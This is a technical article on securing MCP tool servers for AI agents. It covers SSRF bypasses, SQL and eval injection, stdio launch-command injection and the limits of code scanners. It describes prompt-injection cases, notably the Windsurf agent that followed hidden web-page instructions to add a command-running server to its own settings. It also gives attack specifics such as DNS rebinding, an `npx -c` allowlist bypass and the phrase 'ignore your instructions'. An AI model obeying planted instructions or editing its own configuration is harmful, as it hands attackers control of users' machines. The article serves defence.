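*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the IETF, an internet standards body, lists the usual targets of server-side request forgery (SSRF): services that listen only on the server's own machine, services on the internal network, and the address 169.254.169.254, where many cloud machines can request their own credentials. *Otto Support*, by the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, warns that a single mishandled address in an MCP server can give an attacker a foothold in a cloud account.

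Rejecting private addresses is an obvious safeguard, but it failed in the Markdownify server, which converts web pages and documents to Markdown, a simple text format. Originally, the server's page tool checked only that the address wasn't empty. A crafted prompt could make the server request addresses of the attacker's choice and read the responses (CVE-2025-5276), according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the patch, which added two tests. The address had to begin with `http:` or `https:`, and a function called `is_ip_private` had to find that the host wasn't private.

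A user soon commented that the new check was minimal and had inherited every known bypass from the project it came from. The bypass was assigned CVE-2025-65512 in December 2025. *CVE-2025-65512* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, attributes it to host names and redirects. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) listed no fixed version.

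There are several ways around a check like this:

- A host name can point anywhere. An attacker who owns a domain can set its address to 10.0.0.5, which is private, and a check that only reads the name will find nothing wrong with it.
- A public page can redirect. The server checks the first address, fetches it, and receives a response that sends it on to a private one. JavaScript's `fetch` follows redirects automatically, so Markdownify never checked the second address.
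- A name can resolve differently the second time. In DNS rebinding, the attacker's name server returns a public address when the handler checks the name, and a private one a moment later when the server connects.
- One address has several notations. `127.0.0.1`, the machine's own address, can also appear as `127.1`, as `2130706433` or in the IPv6 form `::ffff:127.0.0.1`. Node.js's URL parser converts the first two variants to the usual form before any check, but Python's parser leaves them alone.

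A longer list of forbidden addresses would not fix the first three cases, because the handler checks the text of the first address but the server connects to a different one.

### Fixed destinations and checks on the connection

Letting the developer choose the destination is safer, where the tool's purpose allows it. A weather tool needs only one weather service, so the caller should supply a city and never a web address. This also prevents a hijacked model from leaking a secret by putting it in the address of a public page the attacker owns, which a test for private addresses can't stop.

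The handler still has to build the address carefully. If it appends a value to `https://api.example.com` without a slash, the value `.attacker.example/` changes the host to `api.example.com.attacker.example`. Adding the slash and encoding the value as a single path segment avoids this. The handler should also refuse redirects, since the permitted site may forward requests elsewhere.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases connects agents to databases and other services. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), the toolbox cleaned the values that callers supplied, but its HTTP client followed redirects without restriction and never checked the address it was contacting. A crafted path could therefore make the configured service redirect the toolbox to an internal address. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10.

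A general page reader can't have fixed destinations. For such tools Syed recommends checking the resolved address at the time of connection, and repeating the check for every redirect that the server follows. In Go, the language of Google's toolbox, a developer can attach the check to the part of the client that opens connections:

```go
dialer := &net.Dialer{
    Control: func(network, address string, _ syscall.RawConn) error {
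        target, err := netip.ParseAddrPort(address)
        if err != nil || !isPublic(target.Addr()) {
            return errors.New("destination not allowed")
        }
        return nil
    },
}
client := &http.Client{
    Transport: &http.Transport{DialContext: dialer.DialContext},
}
```

Go calls the `Control` function after resolving the name to a numeric address and just before connecting to it, so there is no second lookup for an attacker to exploit. The check also covers redirects, because they go through the same client. Addresses written in unusual notations have been converted to ordinary ones by then. The developer still has to write `isPublic`, which should reject private, local and other special ranges in both IPv4 and IPv6. The client must also connect directly, because with a proxy the function would check the proxy's address.

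A tool that controls a browser is harder to protect this way. A page can load images and run scripts that make further requests, which go through the browser's own connections. Syed cites a public report of SSRF in Microsoft's Playwright server, which automates a browser. The reported impact included access to sites where the user was logged in. Such a tool also needs network restrictions outside the program.

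In October 2026 it emerged that five organisations had fixed SSRF in their MCP servers after reports from Syed Anas Mohiuddin. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's advisory confirms the details of its case, but most public information about the others comes from Syed's account.

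JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation introduced the flaw. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform fetched addresses that came from data suppliers, so checking only the tool's arguments could have missed them.

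The fixes follow the two designs. Weaviate restricted the relevant settings to a short list of fixed destinations, all Google's own hosts. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding.

Syed had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no common code or owner would all introduce it. The five cases fit that prediction, but one researcher found them by looking specifically for this flaw, so they can't be used to estimate what share of servers has it. Syed says that five US federal government servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

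### Queries and code

In a parameterised query, the standard fix for SQL injection, a placeholder stands where the value belongs and the program passes the value separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT text FROM notes WHERE title = ?", (title,))
```

If the handler pasted `title` between quotation marks instead, the value `x' OR 'a'='a` would return every note. With the placeholder, the database looks for a note with that exact title and finds none.

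Placeholders work only for values. Table, column and database names are part of the query's structure, as is the direction of a sort, so the handler has to check them against a list of permitted options. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, found that this check was missing in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. The server verified the user's login and validated the query, but it put the argument `db_name` in front of the query unchecked. An attacker could therefore add whole statements by including a semicolon in `db_name`. The validator examined only the first part of the query and missed the rest. Apache patched the flaw, CVE-2025-66335, on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported it.

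Many database tools run whatever query the model writes, so placeholders can't protect them, because they only secure values inserted into a fixed query. Some developers try to make such tools safe by checking the query's text. StarTree's server for another analytics database, Apache Pinot, checked that each query began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data. Any query that passed could read any table. The server also accepted HTTP requests without a login from anyone who could reach it, and the flaw (CVE-2026-49257) received the maximum severity score of 10.0. StarTree added an optional login two weeks after Akamai contacted it, but Akamai says the weakness in the query check remains.

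A separate database account with narrow permissions works better, because the database enforces the limits however the attacker words the query. The account should be able to read only the tables that the tool needs. Read-only access to everything would have changed little for Pinot, where the danger was in what a query could read. A read-only transaction is weaker than a read-only account, because if the server accepts several statements at once, a query can end the transaction with `COMMIT` and then change data.

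A handler should never pass untrusted input to `eval` or a similar function that runs text as a program. Developers may be tempted to use `eval` in calculator tools because `eval("2 * 21")` returns the right answer in one line. But in Python, `eval` also runs `__import__("os").getcwd()`, which returns the server's working folder, and another expression could delete files or start a program. Searching the input for dangerous words fails for the same reason it fails with shell commands. A calculator can instead use a small parser that recognises only numbers and arithmetic signs. For plain data such as lists and numbers, `ast.literal_eval` reads the text without running it.

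### What a schema guarantees

Markdownify's input schema described the address only as a string. A stricter schema could have required a valid web address, which would have rejected a string such as "banana" but still accepted `http://169.254.169.254/`. Type and format checks constrain the form of a value, and most attacks use values whose form is correct. A length limit or a strict pattern restricts the value further but rarely determines where a path or address leads.

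A closed list of values does more, because the outsider no longer gets to invent anything:

```json
"site": { "type": "string", "enum": ["news", "weather"] }
```

The handler stores the real address for each word. A hostile web page might still cause the model to request the weather instead of the news, so every entry in the list has to be safe for any caller.

The guarantee holds only if the server enforces the schema, since someone who writes a `tools/call` message by hand can ignore it. JSON Schema, the standard behind these definitions, treats `format` as an annotation by default, so a developer who relies on `"format": "uri"` should check that the validation library enforces it.

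Shi and colleagues collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers on GitHub. All the tools had an input schema, and 77% stated some practical constraint in their parameter descriptions, but under 2% mentioned security in them. They propose adding security guidance to the tool descriptions and having the model review its calls. In tests of this defence with 792 malicious prompts, attacks succeeded 0.13% of the time. However, their threat model covers only attackers who work through the model. A description has no effect on a call sent directly to the server, so it can supplement a guard in the handler but can't replace one.

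### Hostile text in a tool's own results

These checks all protect the handler's actions, but its result may still carry hostile instructions to the model. There is no reliable way to sanitise the result, because language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

A server can return less data. The `count_lines` tool should return only a number, which can't contain an instruction. The version built on `wc` also returns the file's name, which can contain one. A tool that looks up the latest version of a package can return the version without the author's description. An output schema helps only if its fields are limited to numbers or values from a closed list, because a free-text field can hold anything. Only 234 of the tools that Shi and colleagues examined had an output schema.

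A server can also strip text that a person reading the page wouldn't see, such as HTML comments and invisible characters, and label the rest as coming from outside. Labels may make the model less likely to follow instructions in that text, but they don't prevent it. Filtering out phrases like "ignore your instructions" is unreliable because attackers can reword them, and it would also remove innocent text from an article about prompt injection. Syed notes that some servers' error messages include internal file paths and version numbers, which help an attacker plan the next call.

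The log-reading tool in the Kubernetes case can do very little of this, because removing the hostile message would leave an incomplete record of what the pod wrote.

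## Who must check the command that starts a tool server

A host starts each local server by running a command from its configuration. Anyone who can change that command can run programs on the host's machine, however secure the server's code is. In April 2026, this risk led to a public dispute over whether the makers of the MCP software kits or the developers who build applications with them should guard against it.

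### From a settings file to a running program

A host's configuration might contain this entry for the notes server:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["/home/user/notes_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host passes these values to an MCP software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol. The SDK starts the program named in `command` with the arguments in `args`, then exchanges messages with it over stdio. In the official Python SDK, the host passes the values in a `StdioServerParameters` object.

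Cantina, a security company, quotes the code that runs the command in two of the official kits. The TypeScript version sets `shell: false`, but an attacker who controls `command` doesn't need a shell.

The kit has to start a program to determine whether it is an MCP server. If `command` is `touch` and the argument is `/tmp/hi`, the program creates the file and exits before the kit reports that the connection failed.

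The command that starts a tool server becomes an attack route when it comes from someone with fewer rights than the host. It adds no risk when users write it in their own settings, because they could already run the same command in a terminal. A web application may let visitors add servers through a form. A coding tool may read settings from a project's folder, so anyone who can commit to a shared repository can suggest a command to everyone who opens it. The agent itself may be able to write the settings file, in which case an attacker can plant instructions to change it in a web page the agent reads.

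The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance describes an attack on some MCP products in which a web page talks to a local proxy that starts the servers. An attacker who injects a script into the page can steal the proxy's access token and then make the proxy run any command.

### What OX Security demonstrated

OX Security, which sells software that checks code for flaws, began its research with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent whose users can add an MCP server by supplying a command. It traced that command through an adapter made by LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, to Anthropic's original kit. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* attributes flaws in fourteen named products, with twelve CVEs between them, to that kit.

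| How the attacker sets the command | Products |
|---|---|
| Through a settings page or the requests behind it | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Langflow (no CVE) |
| Through the arguments of a permitted program | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
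| Through an agent that edits the settings file | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| Through a stdio option that the settings page doesn't show | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015), Letta (no CVE) |

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how researchers ran commands on six live platforms, including Letta, which hosts agents with long-term memory. Letta's settings page offered only remote servers, which need a web address and no command, but the code behind the page also accepted the stdio type, which starts a server by running a command. The researchers intercepted the request that the page sends to test a connection, changed the type to stdio and added a command, which Letta's production servers ran. Letta has since fixed its hosted service.

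Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent. In the demonstration, the agent read a page the attacker controlled and followed hidden instructions to add an entry to its own MCP settings. The new "server" then started without further action by the user. OX found similar weaknesses in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these tools asked the user to approve the edit at least once, and their makers did not accept the weaknesses as vulnerabilities.

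The cases aren't equally serious. Exploiting LiteLLM's flaw required a login, and on some systems a logged-in administrator may be entitled to run commands anyway. Exploiting Bisheng's flaw also required a login, but anyone could register for an account.

Langflow, IBM's tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who requested one, so an outsider could add a server without logging in. The tool is meant for local use, but OX counted 915 installations reachable from the public internet. Trent (2026) reports in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that, according to an October 2026 IBM bulletin, versions up to 1.12.8 still gave anonymous callers a full administrator's session by default (CVE-2026-93680). Several earlier fixes had only made the tokens expire sooner, and no change to the MCP kit would have fixed the login flaw.

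The figures that made headlines are weaker evidence than these demonstrations. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* counts downloads of the affected software, including those for applications that always start the same fixed command and so aren't exposed. The figure of 200,000 servers is an upper estimate. According to the same summary, nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a harmless imitation of a malicious server. That is a real problem, but it concerns hostile publishers rather than honest developers who pass a form field to the wrong function.

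### Anthropic's reply and what changed afterwards

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic who promotes a rival tool, quotes Anthropic as replying that starting the command was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input, and the makers of FastMCP, another widely used kit, said the specification calls for a subprocess.

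Anthropic also told OX, more specifically, that it did not consider the behaviour a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings file, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*. That is true of an editor that asks first, but not of Windsurf, where the attack needed no approval. It is irrelevant to a web form, where the person who approves the command is the attacker.

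Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* notes that Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The project's own documents therefore now count for more than the company's letters. A July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats injection flaws in the official kits as vulnerabilities. But it says the kits don't protect a client from a malicious stdio server, because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves, because the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

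The maintainers put it more bluntly in their public meeting notes of 31 March 2026, which Cantina quotes: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

Most of the changes have been to wording. After OX's report, Anthropic updated the security policy to recommend caution when using MCP adapters, especially stdio ones. SecurityWeek found no other apparent action by the company, according to its article *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*. The protocol revision of 28 July didn't move responsibility back towards the kits, and Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that it shifted still more enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run.

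Model Context Protocol's roadmap after that release includes work to unify and harden the transports, partly because every feature built on HTTP needs a second design for stdio. The project's security interest group lists isolating stdio processes as a matter for the transports working group. Neither plan would add a check on the command that starts a server.

### Whether the kit could check the command

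Python's `subprocess.run` starts whatever program the caller names, and nobody reports that as a flaw in Python. The MCP kit works in much the same way. It receives `python` and a file name, and those two strings don't show whether the file is the user's notes server or something an attacker uploaded. The application can distinguish strings in its own source code from strings supplied by a visitor, so it may be able to determine which it is.

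Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, extends the comparison to many developer tools. For about a decade, the notebook program Jupyter has started programs named in small JSON files that look almost exactly like MCP settings. Opening a project in VS Code can run a command from the project's container settings. Git runs scripts called hooks from a folder in each repository, which isn't a vulnerability in itself. CVE-2024-32002 was a vulnerability because it let a crafted repository write its own script into that folder while the user was cloning it. Hirschberg wants the same distinction for MCP, so that running the configured command counts as intended behaviour and a fault that lets an outsider change the configuration counts as a vulnerability.

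Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells runtime detection, so it has a commercial interest in where people look for the problem, as OX does. The distinction is still right, and it shows where each of the fourteen products went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the kit made the mistake too easy.

There is good reason to think it did. Separate teams repeatedly made the same error, and OX lists further cases, such as LibreChat and WeKnora, that other researchers had reported independently. A developer who would never pass a form field to `subprocess.run` may well pass one to an object called "server parameters", which sounds like a set of connection details. Adapters such as LangChain's make the mistake easier because they use one settings structure for both kinds of server, with a single field to select between them, so a developer who only wanted to let customers enter web addresses can end up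 accepting commands too. OX went looking for the mistake, so its list can't show how common it is, but fourteen products are enough to show that a sentence in the documentation doesn't prevent it.

OX goes further and says that one change in the official kits, such as a list of permitted commands, would immediately protect every product built on them. Its own findings count against this. Flowise, a tool for building agents visually, already had such a list and also stripped special characters. It refused `touch`, but the researchers got the same result with an entry that the list allowed:

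```json
{ "command": "npx", "args": ["-c", "touch /tmp/pwn"] }
```

`npx` normally downloads and runs JavaScript packages, and its `-c` option runs a command. Moving the list into the kit wouldn't stop the bypass, because the same entry would still get through. flyingpenguin nevertheless takes the bypass as proof that applications can't be expected to filter commands themselves. A kit that refused `npx` and `python` altogether would stop it, but would also block a large share of ordinary local servers.

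### Between no check and an impossible one

A web application rarely needs to accept a command at all. The developer can write the commands into the program and let the user choose one by name:

```python
SERVERS = {
    "notes": StdioServerParameters(
        command="python", args=["/srv/notes_server.py"]),
}
params = SERVERS[choice]
```

With a catalogue of approved servers, an unknown name raises an error, and no text from the user becomes part of a command. Cantina recommends such a catalogue, and it was one of OX's first suggestions to Anthropic. Users can't add a server that the developer hasn't approved. This restriction is tolerable for a hosted service but much less so for a personal coding tool. Users of a hosted service can still add remote servers by web address if the backend rejects every other type. Hiding stdio on the settings page is not enough, as Letta and DocsGPT found.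 The handler that accepts an address also needs the usual protection against SSRF.

A list of permitted launchers is more flexible than a catalogue but much weaker. llmist's *MCP Security* documents a small client library that applies such a list by default but lets developers opt out by marking a command as trusted. The list catches a stray `touch` or `curl`. To stop a deliberate attacker, it would also have to restrict the arguments, including which package `npx` may fetch and in which version, which would make it a catalogue.

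OX also proposed a flag, `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`, which developers would have to set before using commands that aren't fixed in advance. Developers would learn from the flag what the object does, and reviewers could search for it, though it wouldn't block an attack. But the kit can't distinguish fixed commands from others, because an ordinary string doesn't include a record of its origin. If every local server needed the flag, tutorials would soon include it and people would copy it without thinking. A switch that enables stdio for the whole application seems more useful. Programs that only connect to remote servers would leave it off, and a command inserted by an attacker would then fail. Anthropic declined OX's proposals.

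For desktop tools, where the user is the one at risk, asking for consent makes more sense. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* dealt with applications that install a local server with one click, since a link could carry a hostile command. The current guidance requires these applications to show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous, and wait for explicit approval. The rule doesn't cover every way an entry can get into the settings. Many users also can't judge the command they are shown, because `npx` followed by an unfamiliar package name looks the same whether the package is safe or malicious.

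Approval also often remains in force after the approved content changes. In VS Code, once a user trusts a folder, any automatic task that a later commit adds to it will run. Hirschberg prefers the method of direnv, a tool that loads settings when a developer enters a folder. direnv records a hash of the approved file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and requires approval again after any edit. An MCP host that did this would detect when an agent or a colleague changed a command. The hash covers only the settings, though. If the entry has `npx` fetch the latest version of a package, the program can change without any change to the entry, so the entry should name an exact version.

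With signed configuration, the host starts a server only if a trusted party has signed its entry. OX's proposals included signed manifests for marketplaces, tied to each developer's verified identity. A signature shows who wrote the command but not whether it is safe, and someone has to decide whose signatures to trust. A company can manage this by having its IT department sign a short list of entries. Signed configuration would also stop an attack like the one on Windsurf, provided the agent can't access the signing key or turn off the check.

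Cursor made a simpler fix for an earlier flaw that let a hostile prompt get its agent to add a server. It stopped the agent from writing to MCP settings files without approval. Any host that gives its agent general file access needs the same restriction, and it should cover more than MCP settings. An agent that can write to Git's hooks folder, or to the folder where Docker looks for plug-ins, can arrange for a command to run later without changing MCP settings.

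## Scanning source code for dangerous calls

Developers who know the safe forms still forget them, and most people who install a tool server never read its code. A source-code scanner can look for dangerous calls, or sinks, for them. The simplest scanners look only for sinks and do little or nothing to check whether untrusted input reaches them. This makes the scanners fast, and anyone can write a rule for one in a few minutes, but many of their reports are wrong.

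### From text search to syntax trees

The crudest scanner is a text search. On Linux or macOS, this command lists every line in a project that contains `shell=True`:

```
grep -rn "shell=True" .
```

A text search for `shell=True` finds the flaw in `count_lines`. It also lists any comment that warns against `shell=True`, and it misses a call written with spaces, as `shell = True`. A regular expression, which describes a pattern of text instead of a fixed string, can allow for the spaces but can't easily distinguish code from comments.

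getcommit.dev's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found*, by a small vendor that promotes behavioural monitoring, shows how badly this can go. The vendor's scanner applied 14 regular-expression patterns to 19 popular servers in April 2026 and produced 862 findings, most of which turned out to be false when people checked them. Eight projects got the worst possible score, 100, but none of them had a confirmed critical flaw in its production code. The server with a confirmed, serious SQL injection scored 73. Many false alarms came from test files and from copies of other people's libraries. In one MySQL server, the scanner reported SQL injection in the code of a parser that only reads SQL.

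A better scanner first parses the code, as Python itself does before running it. The result is a syntax tree, which records what each piece of code is. For the dangerous line in `count_lines`, the relevant part looks roughly like this:

```
call
  function:  subprocess.check_output
  argument:  command   (a variable)
  shell:     True
  text:      True
```

A syntax tree omits comments and spacing, and rules can check each part of a call separately. Two widely used scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, work this way. Bandit covers only Python and has ready-made rules for calls that start a shell. Semgrep covers more than thirty languages and lets users write rules that look like the code they match.

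### One rule and three handlers

This Semgrep rule reports a shell call unless its command is a fixed string:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: shell-command-not-constant
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This shell command is not a fixed string.
    patterns:
      - pattern: subprocess.$FUNC($CMD, ..., shell=True, ...)
      - pattern-not: subprocess.$FUNC("...", ..., shell=True, ...)
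```

`$FUNC` stands for any function name, `$CMD` for any first argument, and the bare dots for any further arguments. The first pattern matches every `subprocess` call that turns on the shell. The second pattern excludes calls whose first argument is a string written out in the code, because no outsider can change that string.

Suppose the notes server has these three handlers:

```python
def count_lines(note):
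    command = "wc -l " + note
    return subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True, text=True)

def sync_notes():
    return subprocess.check_output(
        SETTINGS["sync_command"], shell=True, text=True)

def find_text(word):
    return run_shell("grep -r " + word + " .")
```

In `count_lines`, the call's first argument is the variable `command`. Semgrep can follow simple assignments, so it would not report the call if `command` always held the same text. Here the text includes `note`, which the caller supplies, so Semgrep correctly reports the call.

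The rule also reports `sync_notes`, because the command comes from the settings. This is a false alarm if only the user can edit those settings, but a real flaw if the agent can edit them, as it could in Windsurf. The scanner can't tell which from the line alone. getcommit.dev's scanner raised a similar false alarm about the official Python kit for MCP, which runs a command through the shell to check which version of `npx` is installed. The alarm was false because the program's name comes from a list of three names in the code.

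The flaw in `find_text` is as bad as the one in `count_lines`, but the rule misses it. The handler contains no `subprocess` call. Instead, it calls `run_shell`, which passes its argument to a shell. That function comes from an installed package of shared utilities, and the scanner doesn't normally read installed packages. If `run_shell` were part of the server's own code, the rule would report the shell call inside it. But it would report the same line even if every handler passed `run_shell` fixed text, so someone would still have to trace the callers, a step that data-flow scanners automate.

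| Code | Real flaw? | Text search for `shell=True` | Syntax-tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment that mentions `shell=True` | No | False alarm | No report |
| A shell call with a fixed command | No | False alarm | No report |
| `count_lines` | Yes | Found | Found |
| `sync_notes`, if only the user edits the settings | No | False alarm | False alarm |
| `find_text` | Yes | Missed | Missed |

### How many of Semgrep's reports are real

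Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, ran Semgrep on 100 MCP servers, a random sample balanced by programming language and by where the servers were listed. They used version 1.86.0 but don't state which rules they applied. Semgrep produced 141 reports, and the researchers confirmed 27 of them (19%) by reproducing the harmful effect in an isolated copy of the server. Most of the false alarms they describe were dangerous calls that no request could reach or that could receive only safe values.

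That standard is strict. A real flaw may count as unconfirmed because the server needs a paid account or a particular database and nobody could get it running. So the share of real flaws among the 141 reports could be somewhat higher than 19%.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, got a precision of 90% with the same scanner, Semgrep. They used its default rules for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, along with its rule sets for security audits and for passwords and keys left in code, then matched the hits to the code of each server's tools. They read through the code of 41 randomly chosen flagged servers and judged 37 to be correctly flagged. They accepted a finding if a tool's parameter went straight into the dangerous call without validation, and they didn't run the servers.

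The two figures measure different things, since Li and Gao counted servers while Zha and colleagues counted individual reports. A report can also pass a check based on reading the code more easily than one that requires producing the effect. But part of the difference is probably a real improvement, because matching hits to tool code removes those in build scripts and test files, which filled getcommit.dev's results. Anyone who runs Semgrep on a tool server can do the same by looking first at the files that define tools.

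### How many real flaws Semgrep finds

Precision does not measure how many flaws a scanner misses. Hou and colleagues collected 32 publicly disclosed flaws in MCP servers and ran several scanners on them. Semgrep found 8. They do not report which version of Semgrep or which rules they used for this test.

Semgrep found 4 of the 10 file-access flaws, including both of Beber's escapes from the reference filesystem server, and the only database flaw. But it found 3 of the 19 flaws that let an attacker run commands or code, and neither of the two SSRF flaws. The flaws it missed include those in the Kubernetes server that ran a command from a hostile log message and the Figma server that built a `curl` command, and the argument injection in the reference Git server. Hou and colleagues explain that Semgrep did well when the mistake was visible in one place, but failed to follow values passed through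 helper functions or wrappers, as in `find_text`.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) tested both scanners on 22 samples of agent code with 42 known flaws. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11. Neither raised a false alarm, but that isn't very reassuring, because the samples were chosen for their flaws and contained little ordinary code. Limited scope explains some of the misses. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configuration files, which Semgrep's rules didn't cover, and Semgrep found only one of the twelve that involved exposed credentials.

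Better rules can detect many more flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. They wrote 47 Semgrep rules based on 229 of its published security advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. The commercial version of Semgrep, which automatically selected about 2,800 rules, detected 21.7% of the later flaws. With the custom rules, the share rose to 66.8%. However, the custom rules also produced many false alarms on current code, which people had to sort through by hand. Because the rules and the test came from the same project, a tool server whose code is written differently would probably benefit less from them.

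Another weakness of rules that look for dangerous calls is that fixing a flaw often leaves the call in place. The repaired `git_diff` tool still passes `target` to Git, but runs two new checks first. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, measured this kind of problem on 20,000 versions of C and C++ programs, half of them vulnerable and half fixed. They ran Semgrep 1.161.0 with 170 rules and counted findings of at least warning level in the files that each fix changed. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable versions and 47.9% of the fixed ones, so its warnings did not help distinguish between them. A single generic rule produced 63% of the findings. C programs fail in different ways from tool servers, so these figures don't apply to tool servers, but developers who fix a flaw should expect the warning to remain.

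### Why tool servers cause so many false alarms

Calls that run shell commands are rare in ordinary web applications, and a reviewer who finds one has good reason to worry. Tool servers exist to run commands, open files, fetch pages and query databases, so such a call is much weaker evidence of a mistake in their code. For example, getcommit.dev's scanner raised four serious warnings about mcp-server-commands because it enabled the shell, even though users install the server for that feature.

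A rule could exclude tools like that by name, but it would also miss a `run_tests` tool that accidentally accepts any command. Whether the call is a flaw depends on what the tool is supposed to do, which can't be reliably determined from the code.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that reports what a server can do instead of whether it has a flaw. It uses keywords and regular expressions to search Python code and tool descriptions for signs of abilities such as running commands or writing files. It adds up the weighted results into a risk score and suggests restrictions, such as giving the server access only to the folders it needs, preferably read-only. The report is useful even for a server with no flaws, because the operator still has to decide on its permissions.

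They tried the program on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its code search detected both of the Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, because the program couldn't yet parse that language, although its rulebook had entries for it. All seven got no risk rating and a score of 0.0. One of them passed text from outside to `eval`, yet someone who looked only at the score could have taken it for the safest of the nine.

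A second mode, which runs the server in a sandbox and watches what it does, flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers got exactly the same score, 60.7, even though their planted problems ranged from hostile tool descriptions to outdated packages. The score may well reflect what those servers had in common when they ran rather than the problem in each.

### Combining scanners and ranking the results

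Each scanner misses different things, so it makes sense to use several. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, did this for 222 Python servers with more than 100 GitHub stars. They ran CodeQL 2.23.8 and Joern 4.0.472, which can both match patterns and follow data through a program. They had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 54 Joern queries for common types of weakness, then refined the queries until they ran without errors. They also ran a Cisco scanner on some of the servers, limited to five files per project.

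The combination produced 15,962 findings in 51 CWE classes, and 191 servers had at least one. Nobody could read that many, so Kumar and colleagues ranked the classes by risk:

risk = (likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × modes of introduction) × (severity × consequences)

The values come from two public catalogues, the CWE and a companion list of attack patterns. "Modes of introduction" is the number of development stages at which the weakness can arise, and "consequences" is the number of kinds of harm listed for it. A server's overall score combines the typical risk of its findings with the logarithm of their number, so going from 9 findings to 99 only doubles the score.

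The ranking would lead a reviewer to look at SQL injection before missing authorization. SQL injection made up only 6.7% of the findings, compared with 30.4% for missing authorization, but its risk score was 83.3 out of 100, compared with 33.3. This order seems sensible, particularly because a local stdio server may need little authorization of its own.

However, the formula ranks types of weakness and gives every instance of a type the same risk, so an SQL injection in an abandoned test script counts as much as one in a public tool. Some of the inputs are doubtful. The number of stages at which a mistake can arise has little to do with how easily an attacker can use it, and 76% of the CWE entries listed no likelihood of exploit, so the researchers filled the gaps from the other catalogue. They acknowledge that the formula gives a very low score, 5.0, to the weakness behind prompt injection,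 in which a server misuses its own privileges on an attacker's behalf. The ranking helps to order a long list of findings, but it doesn't remove false alarms, and the researchers didn't measure how many of the 15,962 findings were real.

Adding a scanner doesn't always add coverage either. *SecDrift* (2026), a study of Python code written by AI models, ran Bandit and Semgrep with their full rule sets on every program. Together they flagged 515 programs, and Bandit alone flagged all 515.

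### Checking every change and enforcing a ban

Speed is the main advantage of these scanners. In the *Agent Audit* tests, Bandit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.90 seconds and Semgrep took 5.94 seconds. A project can therefore scan every proposed change before merging it, while the developer still remembers what the code is for. If the check reports only new findings, the developer has one or two warnings to deal with instead of several hundred.

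Scanning is most reliable when it enforces a ban. A project that starts programs with lists of arguments doesn't need `shell=True`, so its maintainers can ban it from all changes. Every correct match then breaks the rule, whether or not an attacker could exploit it, which leaves little reason to argue about false alarms. The developer of `sync_notes` would have to rewrite the call or ask for a recorded exception.

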